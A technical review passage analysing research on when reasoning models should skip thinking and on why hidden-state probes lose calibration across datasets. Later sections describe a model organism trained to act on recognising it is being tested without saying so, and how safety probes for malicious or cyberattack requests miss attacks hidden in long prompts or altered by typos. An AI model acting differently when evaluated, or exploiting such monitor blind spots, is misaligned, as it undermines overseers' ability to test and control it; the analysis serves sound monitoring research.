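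They used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The datasets were GSM8K (1,319 elementary word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder school problems), AIME25 (the 2025 round of a difficult American mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions). For each question they sampled one response with thinking and one without, and each method then picked one of the two.

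The system forecasts whether the model's answer without thinking will be right, then compares that forecast with a threshold to decide whether the model should think. The decision is therefore the system's, not the model's, and the forecast doesn't cover whether thinking would help. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model was right 24.8% of the time with thinking and 18.2% without, so it got at least 57% of the questions wrong both ways. Even with perfect forecasts, the system would have the model think about all of those questions, using thousands of tokens on each without getting any of them right.

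### The fake thought

In thinking mode, the prompt ends with a marker that opens a thinking section. The model writes its chain of thought, closes the section with another marker and then writes a conclusion. In no-thinking mode, the system closes the section itself, so the model starts with the conclusion. The system can leave the section empty or insert a fake thought, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

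This sentence comes from Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, their 32B model did about as well with it as with real thinking and used less than a third of the tokens. On most of their other benchmarks, thinking was more accurate on a single attempt unless they tightly limited the tokens. Qwen3 models have a built-in switch that inserts an empty thinking section, and their developers trained them to answer directly after it, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026).

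A model can still do some reasoning in no-thinking mode, because its conclusion can include worked steps. The 7B model wrote an average of 268 tokens per GSM8K problem in this mode, compared with 1,687 with thinking. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that six models often still reasoned visibly with thinking turned off, least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones.

The fake thought hardly worked on the 32B model. On AIME25, the model wrote 13,933 tokens in the no-thinking mode and 11,155 in the thinking mode. Tan and colleagues suggest that large models have learned to reason by default and do so even when the prompt skips that step. But Ma and colleagues used the same sentence on the same model and cut its tokens by a factor of two to five, though on mostly different benchmarks. In *Think or Not?* (2025), a different fake thought cut that model's AIME 2025 responses from 9,528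 tokens to 2,322. Some detail of the set-up may therefore explain why the fake thought failed in the first case. Choosing between the two modes makes little difference when they behave alike, and the calibration results cover only the two smaller models.

### Why the start is a harder place to choose

Most of the seven methods come from work on early exit, where a system checks repeatedly during the reasoning whether the model can stop. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents DEER, which checks whenever the model is about to write a word like "Wait". The system makes the model give a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue. In four models, DEER shortened the reasoning by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7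 percentage points.

An early-exit method can use everything the model has worked out so far, and deciding to continue adds only a little time because the method can stop later. A choice made at the start is final, and it must rely on what the model computed while reading the prompt, because the fake thought is the same for every question. If the model can only find the answer by working through the problem in writing, as with the digit-counting task of Xu and colleagues, that evidence can show at most how hard the question looks.

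Yang and colleagues measured how much the reasoning matters by cutting it off after a fifth of its steps. Of the answers that had been right with full reasoning, 60.8% were still right on MATH-500, but only 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

### Seven ways to choose

| Method | What it uses before any real reasoning |
|---|---|
| ProbeConf | A probe's estimate, from the last layer's hidden state, that the answer is right |
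| DEER | The probability the model gives to an answer it has to produce at once |
| Entropy | How spread out the model's output probabilities are |
| PromptConf | The model's stated confidence, in one of ten bands |
| Dynasor-CoT | How many of three immediate answers agree |
| Pre-Judge | The model's own verdict on whether the question needs slow thinking |
| FlashThink | A second model's verdict on whether the thought so far is enough to solve the question |

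FlashThink never skipped the thinking, because its second model correctly classified "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" as not enough to solve a problem. Tan and colleagues nevertheless count this as a weakness of prompt-based methods.

DEER's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the most likely tokens in the trial answer:

C = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₗ)^(1/*l*).

An answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. At the start, however, this score is for a different answer from the one the model would give in no-thinking mode, because DEER makes the model answer immediately, whereas no-thinking mode lets it write a short solution first. A model that can't do a word problem in one step may still get it right after 200 tokens of working. Trial answers can also mislead in the middle of reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes Qwen3 models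 as overconfident in their trial answers, and found that stopping based on this confidence alone gave lower accuracy than checking whether the model closed its thinking section after the trial answer.

Entropy comes from *Think or Not?*, whose system computes it over the possible answers after each reasoning step and stops reasoning when the average falls below a threshold. This method halved the tokens used by the model QwQ-32B and raised accuracy by 1.1%. Tan and colleagues compute entropy only once, at the end of the fake thought, and left it out of their calibration results because of numerical problems.

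### A probe far from its training data

ProbeConf is the only one of the seven that reads hidden states. It uses a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on hidden states taken at the end of a stretch of reasoning, when the model had just reached an intermediate answer. Tan and colleagues apply the probe after the fake thought, before the model has written any reasoning. It therefore has to score an answer the model hasn't written yet, from a kind of hidden state that wasn't in the probe's training data.

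The appendix lists MATH-500 as the probe's training data, but this is probably a slip, because Zhang and colleagues trained on the separate MATH training set and kept MATH-500 for testing. If it is not a slip, the probe's MATH-500 results come from questions it had trained on. Either way, MATH-500 is the dataset most like the probe's training data, and the probe has its lowest ECE there for both models.

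### Worse than a constant forecast

The paper's accuracy figures can be used to compare its Brier scores with those of a constant forecast, which the paper doesn't do. The constant forecast always predicts the base rate, here the model's no-thinking accuracy ȳ on each dataset, and scores ȳ(1 − ȳ). The table shows these calculated scores next to the published ones.

| Model and dataset | No-thinking accuracy | ProbeConf ECE | Constant, Brier | ProbeConf, Brier | DEER, Brier | Dynasor-CoT, Brier |
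|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.7% | 0.122 | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.262 | 0.261 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 68.6% | 0.078 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.270 | 0.264 |
| 1.5B, AIME25 | 20.0% | 0.447 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.203 | 0.259 |
| 1.5B, GPQA-Diamond | 18.2% | 0.407 | 0.149 | 0.322 | 0.250 | 0.391 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.296 | 0.109 | 0.222 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 78.0% | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
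| 7B, AIME25 | 26.7% | 0.401 | 0.196 | 0.364 | 0.181 | 0.200 |
| 7B, GPQA-Diamond | 19.2% | 0.528 | 0.155 | 0.436 | 0.273 | 0.579 |

The constant forecast beats 22 of the 24 published scores. ProbeConf ties it on MATH-500 for the 1.5B model, and DEER beats it on AIME25 for the 7B model. If the constant forecast were off by ten percentage points, it would still beat 21 of the 24.

The ECE figures help explain why. On GPQA-Diamond, the 7B model was right 19.2% of the time, so forecasts that were too low can account for at most 0.192 of the probe's ECE of 0.528. Most of the error must be overconfidence. If all of it is overconfidence, the average forecast was 0.72 (0.192 + 0.528), and a constant forecast of 0.72 would have a Brier score of 0.434. The probe's Brier score was 0.436, so varying the forecast from question to question apparently didn't improve it.

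On GSM8K, most of the same probe's error must come from forecasts that were too low. The model was right 87.6% of the time, so forecasts that were too high can account for at most 0.124 of the ECE of 0.296. The probe underestimated the model's accuracy on the easy problems and greatly overestimated it on the hard ones, so no single offset could correct both.

The probe's scores could still help choose a mode if they ranked the questions well, but a threshold chosen on GSM8K could be badly wrong for GPQA-Diamond.

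### How many AIME problems?

On AIME25, ProbeConf had a ROC-AUC of 0.722 for the 1.5B model, well above the other methods, but DEER did best for the 7B model. Tan and colleagues take such reversals as evidence that the methods are highly sensitive to the model and the dataset.

The appendix lists AIME25 as having 30 problems, but every accuracy and no-thinking rate reported for it is a multiple of 1/15, such as 33.3%, 40.0% or 46.7%. If all 30 problems had been scored, about half of these figures should fall between those multiples, at values such as 36.7%. None do, so the researchers probably scored only 15 problems. The competition has two exams of 15 problems each, and they may have used just one.

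Without thinking, the 1.5B model got three of 15 problems right, an accuracy of 20%. Assuming the ROC-AUC uses the same correctness labels as the Brier score, it compares each of the three right answers with each of the 12 wrong ones, which makes 36 pairs. Ranking 26 of those pairs correctly would give the reported value of 0.722.

By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of this value is about 0.18 with 15 problems and 0.13 with 30, so the usual 95% interval includes 0.5 in both cases. By direct count, a probe that ranked the problems at random would score at least 0.722 about 15% of the time with 15 problems and about 5% of the time with 30. Chance is even harder to rule out because this result was picked from several methods, datasets and models.

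The accuracy gains on AIME25 are equally fragile. ProbeConf raised the accuracy of both smaller models by 6.7 percentage points, which is one test question. The 1.5B model's responses with thinking also averaged 15,214 tokens, close to the limit of 16,384. Many of them must have hit the limit, so the shorter mode could score higher just because its responses finished.

### Thresholds chosen by hand

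For ProbeConf, DEER and Entropy, Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand after seeing the results. They looked first for thresholds that clearly raised accuracy. Where there were none, they chose thresholds that gave the three methods similar accuracy or similar no-thinking rates. PromptConf and Dynasor-CoT always used their highest possible score as the threshold. Tan and colleagues conclude that internal information is more useful than prompting, but only the internal methods had the advantage of thresholds chosen after seeing the results.

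A fairer test is to compare each method with a random choice that sends the same share of questions to no-thinking mode. Its expected accuracy is

thinking accuracy − share × (thinking accuracy − no-thinking accuracy).

The paper plots a random baseline against token usage but doesn't report this comparison. The table gives it for the 7B model, calculated from the published accuracies and no-thinking rates.

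| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeConf | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| DEER | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Entropy | +0.8 | +0.9 | +8.1 |
| PromptConf | +0.6 | +1.1 | −2.8 |
| Dynasor-CoT | +1.2 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| Pre-Judge | +0.7 | +1.0 | −2.7 |

*Percentage points of accuracy above or below a random choice with the same no-thinking rate.*

On the two mathematics datasets, the prompt-based methods did about as well as the internal ones, and ProbeConf did worst of all. A method's score can rise or fall more if it skips thinking on more questions, but ProbeConf, DEER and Entropy skipped thinking at equal rates on these two datasets, so the skip rate can't explain why ProbeConf scored lower than the other two. On GPQA-Diamond, every prompt-based method in the table did worse than random, while every internal method did better.

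Selecting by entropy skipped thinking on 26.8% of the questions there and still scored 48.0%, slightly above the 47.5% for thinking every time. It got about 16 more of the 198 questions right than random selection, which is probably too large a gain to come from the choice of threshold alone. So the model's output probabilities contained useful information about where thinking could be skipped, even though the hidden-state probe made little use of any such information.

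### Errors in the published table

Some of the printed savings don't match the token counts beside them.

| Entry | Printed change in tokens | Recalculated change |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, ProbeConf, MATH-500 | −27.5% | −3.7% |
| 7B, DEER, GSM8K | −10.8% | −12.5% |
| 7B, Entropy, GSM8K | −7.2% | −10.8% |
| 32B, PromptConf, GSM8K | −59.0% | −7.9% |
| 32B, Dynasor-CoT, GSM8K | −7.9% | −4.7% |

The first error matters most because it makes the probe look efficient on the dataset where it is best calibrated. The text also lists ProbeConf's token saving on AIME25 as 26.6% for the 1.5B model, but that is the 7B model's figure. The token counts for the 1.5B model give 23.8%.

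Several no-thinking rates for the 1.5B model are wrong too. FlashThink is listed at 100% on all four datasets, but its accuracy and token counts exactly match those from thinking every time, and the text gives its rate as 0%. Entropy has the same accuracy, no-thinking rate and average token count (12,784) on AIME25 for both smaller models. Two models are very unlikely to average exactly the same number of tokens, so one row may be a copy of the other.

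None of these errors affects the comparison with the constant forecast, which uses only the no-thinking accuracies and the Brier scores.

### Probes and prompts built for the choice

ProbeConf's probe was built for another purpose, so its weak results don't show that hidden states lack the necessary information. *Self-Route* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe specifically to choose between modes. The model first writes a brief outline of how it would solve the problem, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the outline. Training on problems that covered the whole range of difficulty worked better than training on GSM8K alone. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the probe's accuracy from 78% to 83% at predicting whether the short mode would succeed.

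With this probe, Qwen3-8B averaged 82.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 84.5% when it always thought and 69.4% when it never did. It used 54% fewer tokens than when it always thought. Much of this gain comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, since the system almost never used thinking on GSM8K and almost always did on the 2024 AIME problems. The gain within a benchmark is less clear. On MATH-500, the system scored 91.4%, above the roughly 89.2% expected from a random mix of the two modes with the same number of tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 53.6%, below the roughly 55.6% expected from such a mix.

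Prompting also did better in *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of switching modes on six newer models. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 47.6% over five benchmarks when a prompt let it choose how much to think, compared with 40.9% when it always thought and 42.4% when it never did. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same approach saved most of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 32.9%. The best method varied with model size and task type, so the ranking of methods on two small models from early 2025 is a poor guide to what will work on another model.

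### Real instability and possible noise

ProbeConf's calibration is unstable across datasets. Its ECE rises from 0.078 on MATH-500 to 0.407 on GPQA-Diamond for the 1.5B model, and from 0.128 to 0.528 for the 7B model. Sampling error can't account for these increases, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average an ECE of only about 0.07 on 200 questions with ten bins. We can't tell from these results how much of the increase comes from the unfamiliar questions and how much from the unfamiliar reading position, because both changed at once.

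The change of winner on AIME25 may be noise, because with three or four right answers per model, the order of the methods could easily reverse even if they were all equally good. On GPQA-Diamond, a ROC-AUC of around 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so modest differences between methods are inconclusive too. The standard error is closer to 0.02 on GSM8K and MATH-500, so those datasets are much better for detecting a real change in ranking.

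More runs per problem would only partly help. *AdaptThink* (2025) sampled 16 responses per problem in each mode, but repeated runs don't increase the number of problems beyond 15. A reliable comparison on competition mathematics would need problems from several more years of the AIME.

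## Why a probe works on one dataset and fails on another

Researchers usually test a probe on new examples from its home dataset, the one they trained it on, but a system in use gets different requests. If the weather assistant moves from a travel site, where most questions are about today's weather, to an office, where most are about meetings, the probe may predict tool calls less well.

In Tan and colleagues' test of thinking modes, the questions and the reading position changed together, so it is unclear which change worsened the calibration. Different causes affect the scores in different ways, but several often act at once.

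| What changed | ROC-AUC on the new data | Probabilities | What may repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | about the same | mostly too high or mostly too low | correcting for the new base rate |
| The link between hidden states and the label | falls, sometimes to 0.5 | unreliable | retraining on the new data |
| A shortcut stopped working | high on one dataset, near 0.5 on others | unreliable | training data without the shortcut |
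| The length, wording or format of the text | may hardly fall | wrong for the altered requests | reading other tokens |

### The base rate

Suppose the model calls the weather tool on 80% of requests at the travel site, and the probe gives one request a probability of 0.8. That is the base rate, so the hidden state has added no information. The right forecast for the same request at the office would be 0.2, because the model calls the tool on 20% of requests there.

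The general correction works with odds, the probability of a call divided by the probability of no call. If the old base rate is π and the new one is π′, a forecast *p* becomes *p*′, where

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Here the old base-rate odds are 4 and the new ones are 0.25, so the correction divides every forecast's odds by 16. A forecast of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 0.25, or a probability of 0.2.

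| Forecast learned at an 80% base rate | Correct forecast at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

Without the correction, a system that acts on any forecast above 0.9 would act on requests whose true probability is as low as 0.36. Measuring the ROC-AUC would not reveal this error, because the correction never changes the order of the forecasts. It adds one constant to every raw score, like Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1.

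The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that both the requests that lead to a call and those that don't are of the same kinds as before. If the office also asks new kinds of weather question, the correction may help but won't be exact.

### Probes for correctness on competition problems

Zhang and colleagues tested how well correctness probes transfer between datasets, using six reasoning models and four datasets: GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. They split each chain of thought into pieces at words like "wait" and "alternatively", then had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the intermediate answer in each piece and check it against the answer key. The probe predicts whether that answer is correct from the model's hidden state at the end of the piece.

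The paper describes ECE as below 0.1 when a probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on. That holds for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Three more round to 0.10, and the other three are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14. Results are more mixed when a probe is tested on a different dataset. The table gives these transfer results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with ROC-AUC first and ECE in brackets.

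| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe trained on AIME itself scored 0.80 on AIME, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers just as well, but its ECE was three times as high.

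The difference in base rates explains most of the probe's calibration error on AIME. In the KnowLogic training data, 44% of the intermediate answers were right. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% were right on the AIME test. A forecaster that gave every AIME answer a probability of 0.44 would have an ECE of 0.32, almost the same as the probe's 0.31.

The KnowLogic probe for a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, offers a second check. The probe's training data had a base rate of 21%. The test base rates in this table are again inferred from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

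| Tested on | Answers that were right | Difference from 21% | ECE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 63% | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| MATH | about 56% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| AIME | about 15% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The calibration error follows the change in base rate closely, while the ROC-AUC hardly varies. This probe was well calibrated on AIME, the dataset that caused the trouble for the 8B model.

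The change in base rate alone would have made the 8B model's probe worse calibrated on AIME than it was. On MATH, the probe's forecasts for wrong answers averaged roughly 0.47, judging by its Brier score of 0.14 and the share of right answers. If its average forecasts for right and wrong answers had stayed the same on AIME, its ECE there would have been about 0.4. It was 0.28, so the probe must have lowered its forecasts on the harder problems, but not by enough. Applying the full odds correction to those forecasts would probably push them too low.

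The 8B model is also the worst case. For the other five models, probes trained on other datasets had an ECE on AIME between 0.05 and 0.23. The appendix tables repeat the same in-dataset results for every model, so the listed gains and losses are wrong and only the transfer scores are usable.

Even the AIME "home" result involves a change of base rate. The probe was trained on problems from the 1983 to 2024 competitions, on which 35% of the 8B model's intermediate answers were right, and tested on problems from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.11, about what a constant forecast of 12% would get. The scores are also imprecise. If the 323 intermediate answers in the test were independent, a ROC-AUC of 0.81 would have a standard error of about 0.04. They come from only 30 problems, so the true standard error is larger, and the difference between 0.76 and 0.81 could be chance.

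Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the 8B model's reasoning at the first intermediate answer whose forecast reached a set threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

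This test used a probe trained on MATH, so we can't draw conclusions about other datasets from it. The same probe's forecasts were too high on AIME, so a threshold of 0.85 would probably accept many more wrong answers there than it would if the forecasts were calibrated.

### When the same hidden state means something else

A change in the base rate does not affect how the probe ranks examples, but the ranking gets worse if hidden states that were associated with a positive label in the old data are associated with a negative one in the new data.

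In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), two models wrote programs and then judged each one with a single "Yes" or "No". A probe read the hidden state just before this verdict and predicted whether the verdict would be right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, had a ROC-AUC of 0.699 there but 0.480 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. A probe trained on BigCodeBench had a ROC-AUC of 0.639 there and 0.516 on LiveCodeBench.

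The accuracy of the model's own verdicts may explain much of this. The published rates imply that its "Yes" verdicts were right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 46% of the time on BigCodeBench, while its "No" verdicts were right about 74% of the time on both. Training on LiveCodeBench's puzzles would not teach a probe to give "Yes" verdicts low scores, even though most of them are wrong on BigCodeBench's practical tasks.

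Probe performance fell less when the programming language changed. For probes trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another, the average ROC-AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.668. The probability the model assigned to its own verdict was less predictive but barely changed, going from 0.644 to 0.643. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on six directions in the hidden state, chosen because changing them changed the verdict. That probe fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. This advantage did not carry over to their second model, GPT-OSS-20B, or to a change of benchmark.

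The broadest test of transfer comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, who trained over 2,000 probes for correctness. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). A system rejects the answers it trusts least, one after another, and after each rejection records the average quality of the answers that remain. If *A* is the area under the resulting curve,

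PRR = (*A*(probe) − *A*(random)) / (*A*(perfect) − *A*(random)).

If a probe rejects two right and two wrong answers in the order wrong, right, wrong, right, the share of right answers among the remaining four, three, two and one is 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.67. A perfect order would average 0.79 and a random one 0.5. The PRR is the probe's gain over random divided by the perfect order's gain, which is 0.57 here. The ROC-AUC is 0.75. Both measure only ranking, but a PRR of 0 means the ranking is no better than random, and a negative PRR means it is worse. The PRR also works when answers have scores between 0 and 1 instead of right-or-wrong labels.

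Stacey and colleagues tested the probes on three datasets with short answers, averaging about two words, and three with long answers, averaging about 37 words. They always trained on 1,800 examples and varied only their source. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the most robust type of probe, a small network that reads a middle layer and averages the hidden states over the response.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
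|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None: the model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The method in the last row multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It needs no training, so a change of training data can't harm it. On short answers, it beat the probe on every dataset except the one the probe was trained on. For Gemma 2 9B, it beat the probe on that dataset too, 0.64 to 0.58.

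The hidden states still contained information about correctness, because linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately continued to work. The relationship between hidden states and correctness changed from dataset to dataset. Retraining a probe on the new data where it fails is therefore a useful check. If the retrained probe succeeds, the original had used the wrong direction for that data.

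The near-zero results on long answers partly reflect how the researchers scored correctness. The labels came from AlignScore, a program that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, bare yes-or-no answers got low AlignScores. When the researchers used GPT-5 to judge correctness in both training and testing, the PRR on PubMedQA was 0.69 for probes trained on PubMedQA itself, 0.31 for those trained on the nine other datasets and 0.46 for those trained on a different task. Probes trained on GPT-5's judgements but scored by AlignScore did no better than guessing, even when they were trained on PubMedQA. Probes for long answers can therefore transfer to some extent, but only if correctness is defined the same way in training and testing.

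### Choices that matter only on new data

Some details of a probe hardly affect its score on the dataset it was trained on but make a large difference on other datasets. Stacey and colleagues compared several of these details on three of their datasets, averaging the results over both models.

| Hidden states the probe uses | Home dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the response | 0.58 | 0.25 |
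| Last layer, average over the response | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the response | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Scores on the training dataset alone give no reason to prefer the average over the last response token. The probe in the final row matters most for forecasting, because it is the only one that can be used before the model writes anything. It did reasonably well on the dataset it was trained on but was almost useless on a different task.

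The individual figures are not very stable. When the researchers retrained the middle-layer probe with five random seeds and tested it on one dataset, the PRR had a standard deviation of 0.03 after training on the same task and 0.10 after training on a different task. Averaging over three datasets halved the 0.10. The main results use a single seed and report an average PRR of 0.30 after training on a different task. The average over five seeds was 0.22, so the published numbers may be slightly too high.

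The same researchers propose a remedy, which is to rely less on the probe the further a request lies from its training data. They measure the distance from the new hidden state to the training states, allowing for how much those vary in each direction, and rank it among the training examples' own distances. If *R* is this rank on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's own probability gets a weight of

*R* + 0.5 if *R* ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise,

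and the probe gets the rest. Even the most familiar request gives the probe only half the weight.

On Llama's short answers, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.61 when trained on the nine other datasets, better than either part alone. With more distant training data it scored 0.57, because it had come to use only the model's own probability. On long answers, where that probability is uninformative, the combination lowered the same-dataset score from 0.32 to 0.20 and did not improve the score in any other setting. Its output is not a probability, and it combines ranks over a whole test set, so a live system that gets one request at a time would need an adapted version.

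### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built probes that transferred much better, at least between factual topics. They trained the probes on trivia questions to predict, from the hidden state at the question's last token, whether the model would answer correctly. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also trained a classifier that used only the text, encoded by a separate embedding model. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest ROC-AUC among the six models.

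| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (home) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The trivia probe scored near chance on GSM8K no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. About 2,560 questions were enough to match the results from all 48,540, so more trivia would not have helped. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on it, so the hidden states did contain the information, but in a different direction from the one the trivia probe had learned.

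The paper suggests that recalling facts and reasoning with numbers may rely on separate internal checks. The success on simple sums makes it unlikely that arithmetic alone explains the failure. The number of steps may matter more, since the medal questions, which combine a sport, an event and a year, were also harder to predict than the other factual ones. Zhang and colleagues' finding that a probe transfers between GSM8K and MATH is consistent with this, because both datasets need several steps. But their probe read a finished intermediate answer, which is easier than predicting from the question.

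More varied training data seems to have helped probes transfer to other datasets. Probes trained on the narrower datasets transferred inconsistently, and their directions were mostly at right angles to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some probes learned cues specific to one dataset. Their method gives no probabilities, so the study can't show whether probes that still rank well on a new dataset also stay calibrated.

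### Shortcuts

The text classifier beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models, but it did worse than the probe on questions about cities in all six, and on sums it was often worse than guessing. It had presumably learned which trivia topics the models usually get right, a shortcut that doesn't help with addition. A probe that relies on topic can fail in the same way.

A shortcut in the test data can also make a probe look good by accident. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign with probes built on the original model, which had never learned to use it. Since the probes target something the model does, this is evidence about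 behaviour rather than correctness.

One of the probes, read just before the reasoning, had these scores:

| Prompts | ROC-AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.931 | 0.920 to 0.942 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.477 | 0.442 to 0.512 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.452 to 0.535 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.385 to 0.502 |

Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with a ROC-AUC of 0.973. Any direction that separates the two kinds of prompt will therefore score well, even if it is unrelated to being tested. The narrow interval around 0.931 does not account for this, because it covers only the variation from drawing different BBH prompts. The same probe's score on BBH dropped to 0.427 at the start of the reasoning.

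A researcher who tested only on BBH would have reported an excellent detector. The pooled scores that Ri and colleagues reported for refusals could mislead in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

### Typos and long prompts

Small changes to the text can move a hidden state a long way. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a single typo rotated the hidden state at the affected token by 43° to 56° in three models. About ten tokens later, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads the last token of a message is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end.

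One probe predicts whether a user's message is malicious, rather than what the model will decide. Adding about three ordinary typos to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark, lowered ROC-AUC only from 0.998 to 0.9925. But at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many. Choosing a new threshold couldn't recover the loss, because the typos had moved some malicious messages' scores below those of harmless ones.

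The best repair for a probe that reads one token was to append a short fixed text after the message, in a separate copy of the computation, and read the hidden state there. The effect of the typos had mostly faded by that point, and the loss they caused shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. New datasets hurt the ranking more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, ROC-AUC dropped from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos.

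A probe trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, again a property of the request. A linear probe trained on short prompts, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. The long prompts surrounded the request with large amounts of ordinary code. An attack that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.01% of the average.

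An alternative is to take the highest score of any token in the prompt. This finds the attack, but a long prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance, and one such probe flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A compromise that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

Averaging over tokens made the correctness probes of Stacey and colleagues more robust but made this one much worse, probably because the information is distributed differently across the tokens. Averaging reduces noise from single tokens when the whole response bears on the label, but it dilutes the signal when only a few tokens do. A forecast from the last token of a long prompt has a related weakness, because it depends on attention having carried the relevant detail to that token.

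### How far this carries over to a model's choices

Most of this evidence concerns correctness, and some concerns the user's intent. Only the section-sign experiment tests predictions of something the model does. The base-rate correction applies unchanged to the model's choices, because it doesn't depend on what the label means. It is also easier to apply to choices than to correctness. A developer can find the new base rate of tool calls by running the model on a few hundred new requests and counting the calls, while finding the new base rate of correct answers also requires someone to supply the right answers.

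Base rates of choices, however, can move further and faster. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, the model used the section sign on 5.0% of the prompts from one safety benchmark, and on 94.3% of the same prompts after they added a statement to the developer's instructions that it was being evaluated. How often a weather assistant checks the forecast could shift just as much overnight if its instructions changed from "use tools sparingly" to "always check the forecast". The hidden states would change as well, so correcting for the base rate alone might not be enough.

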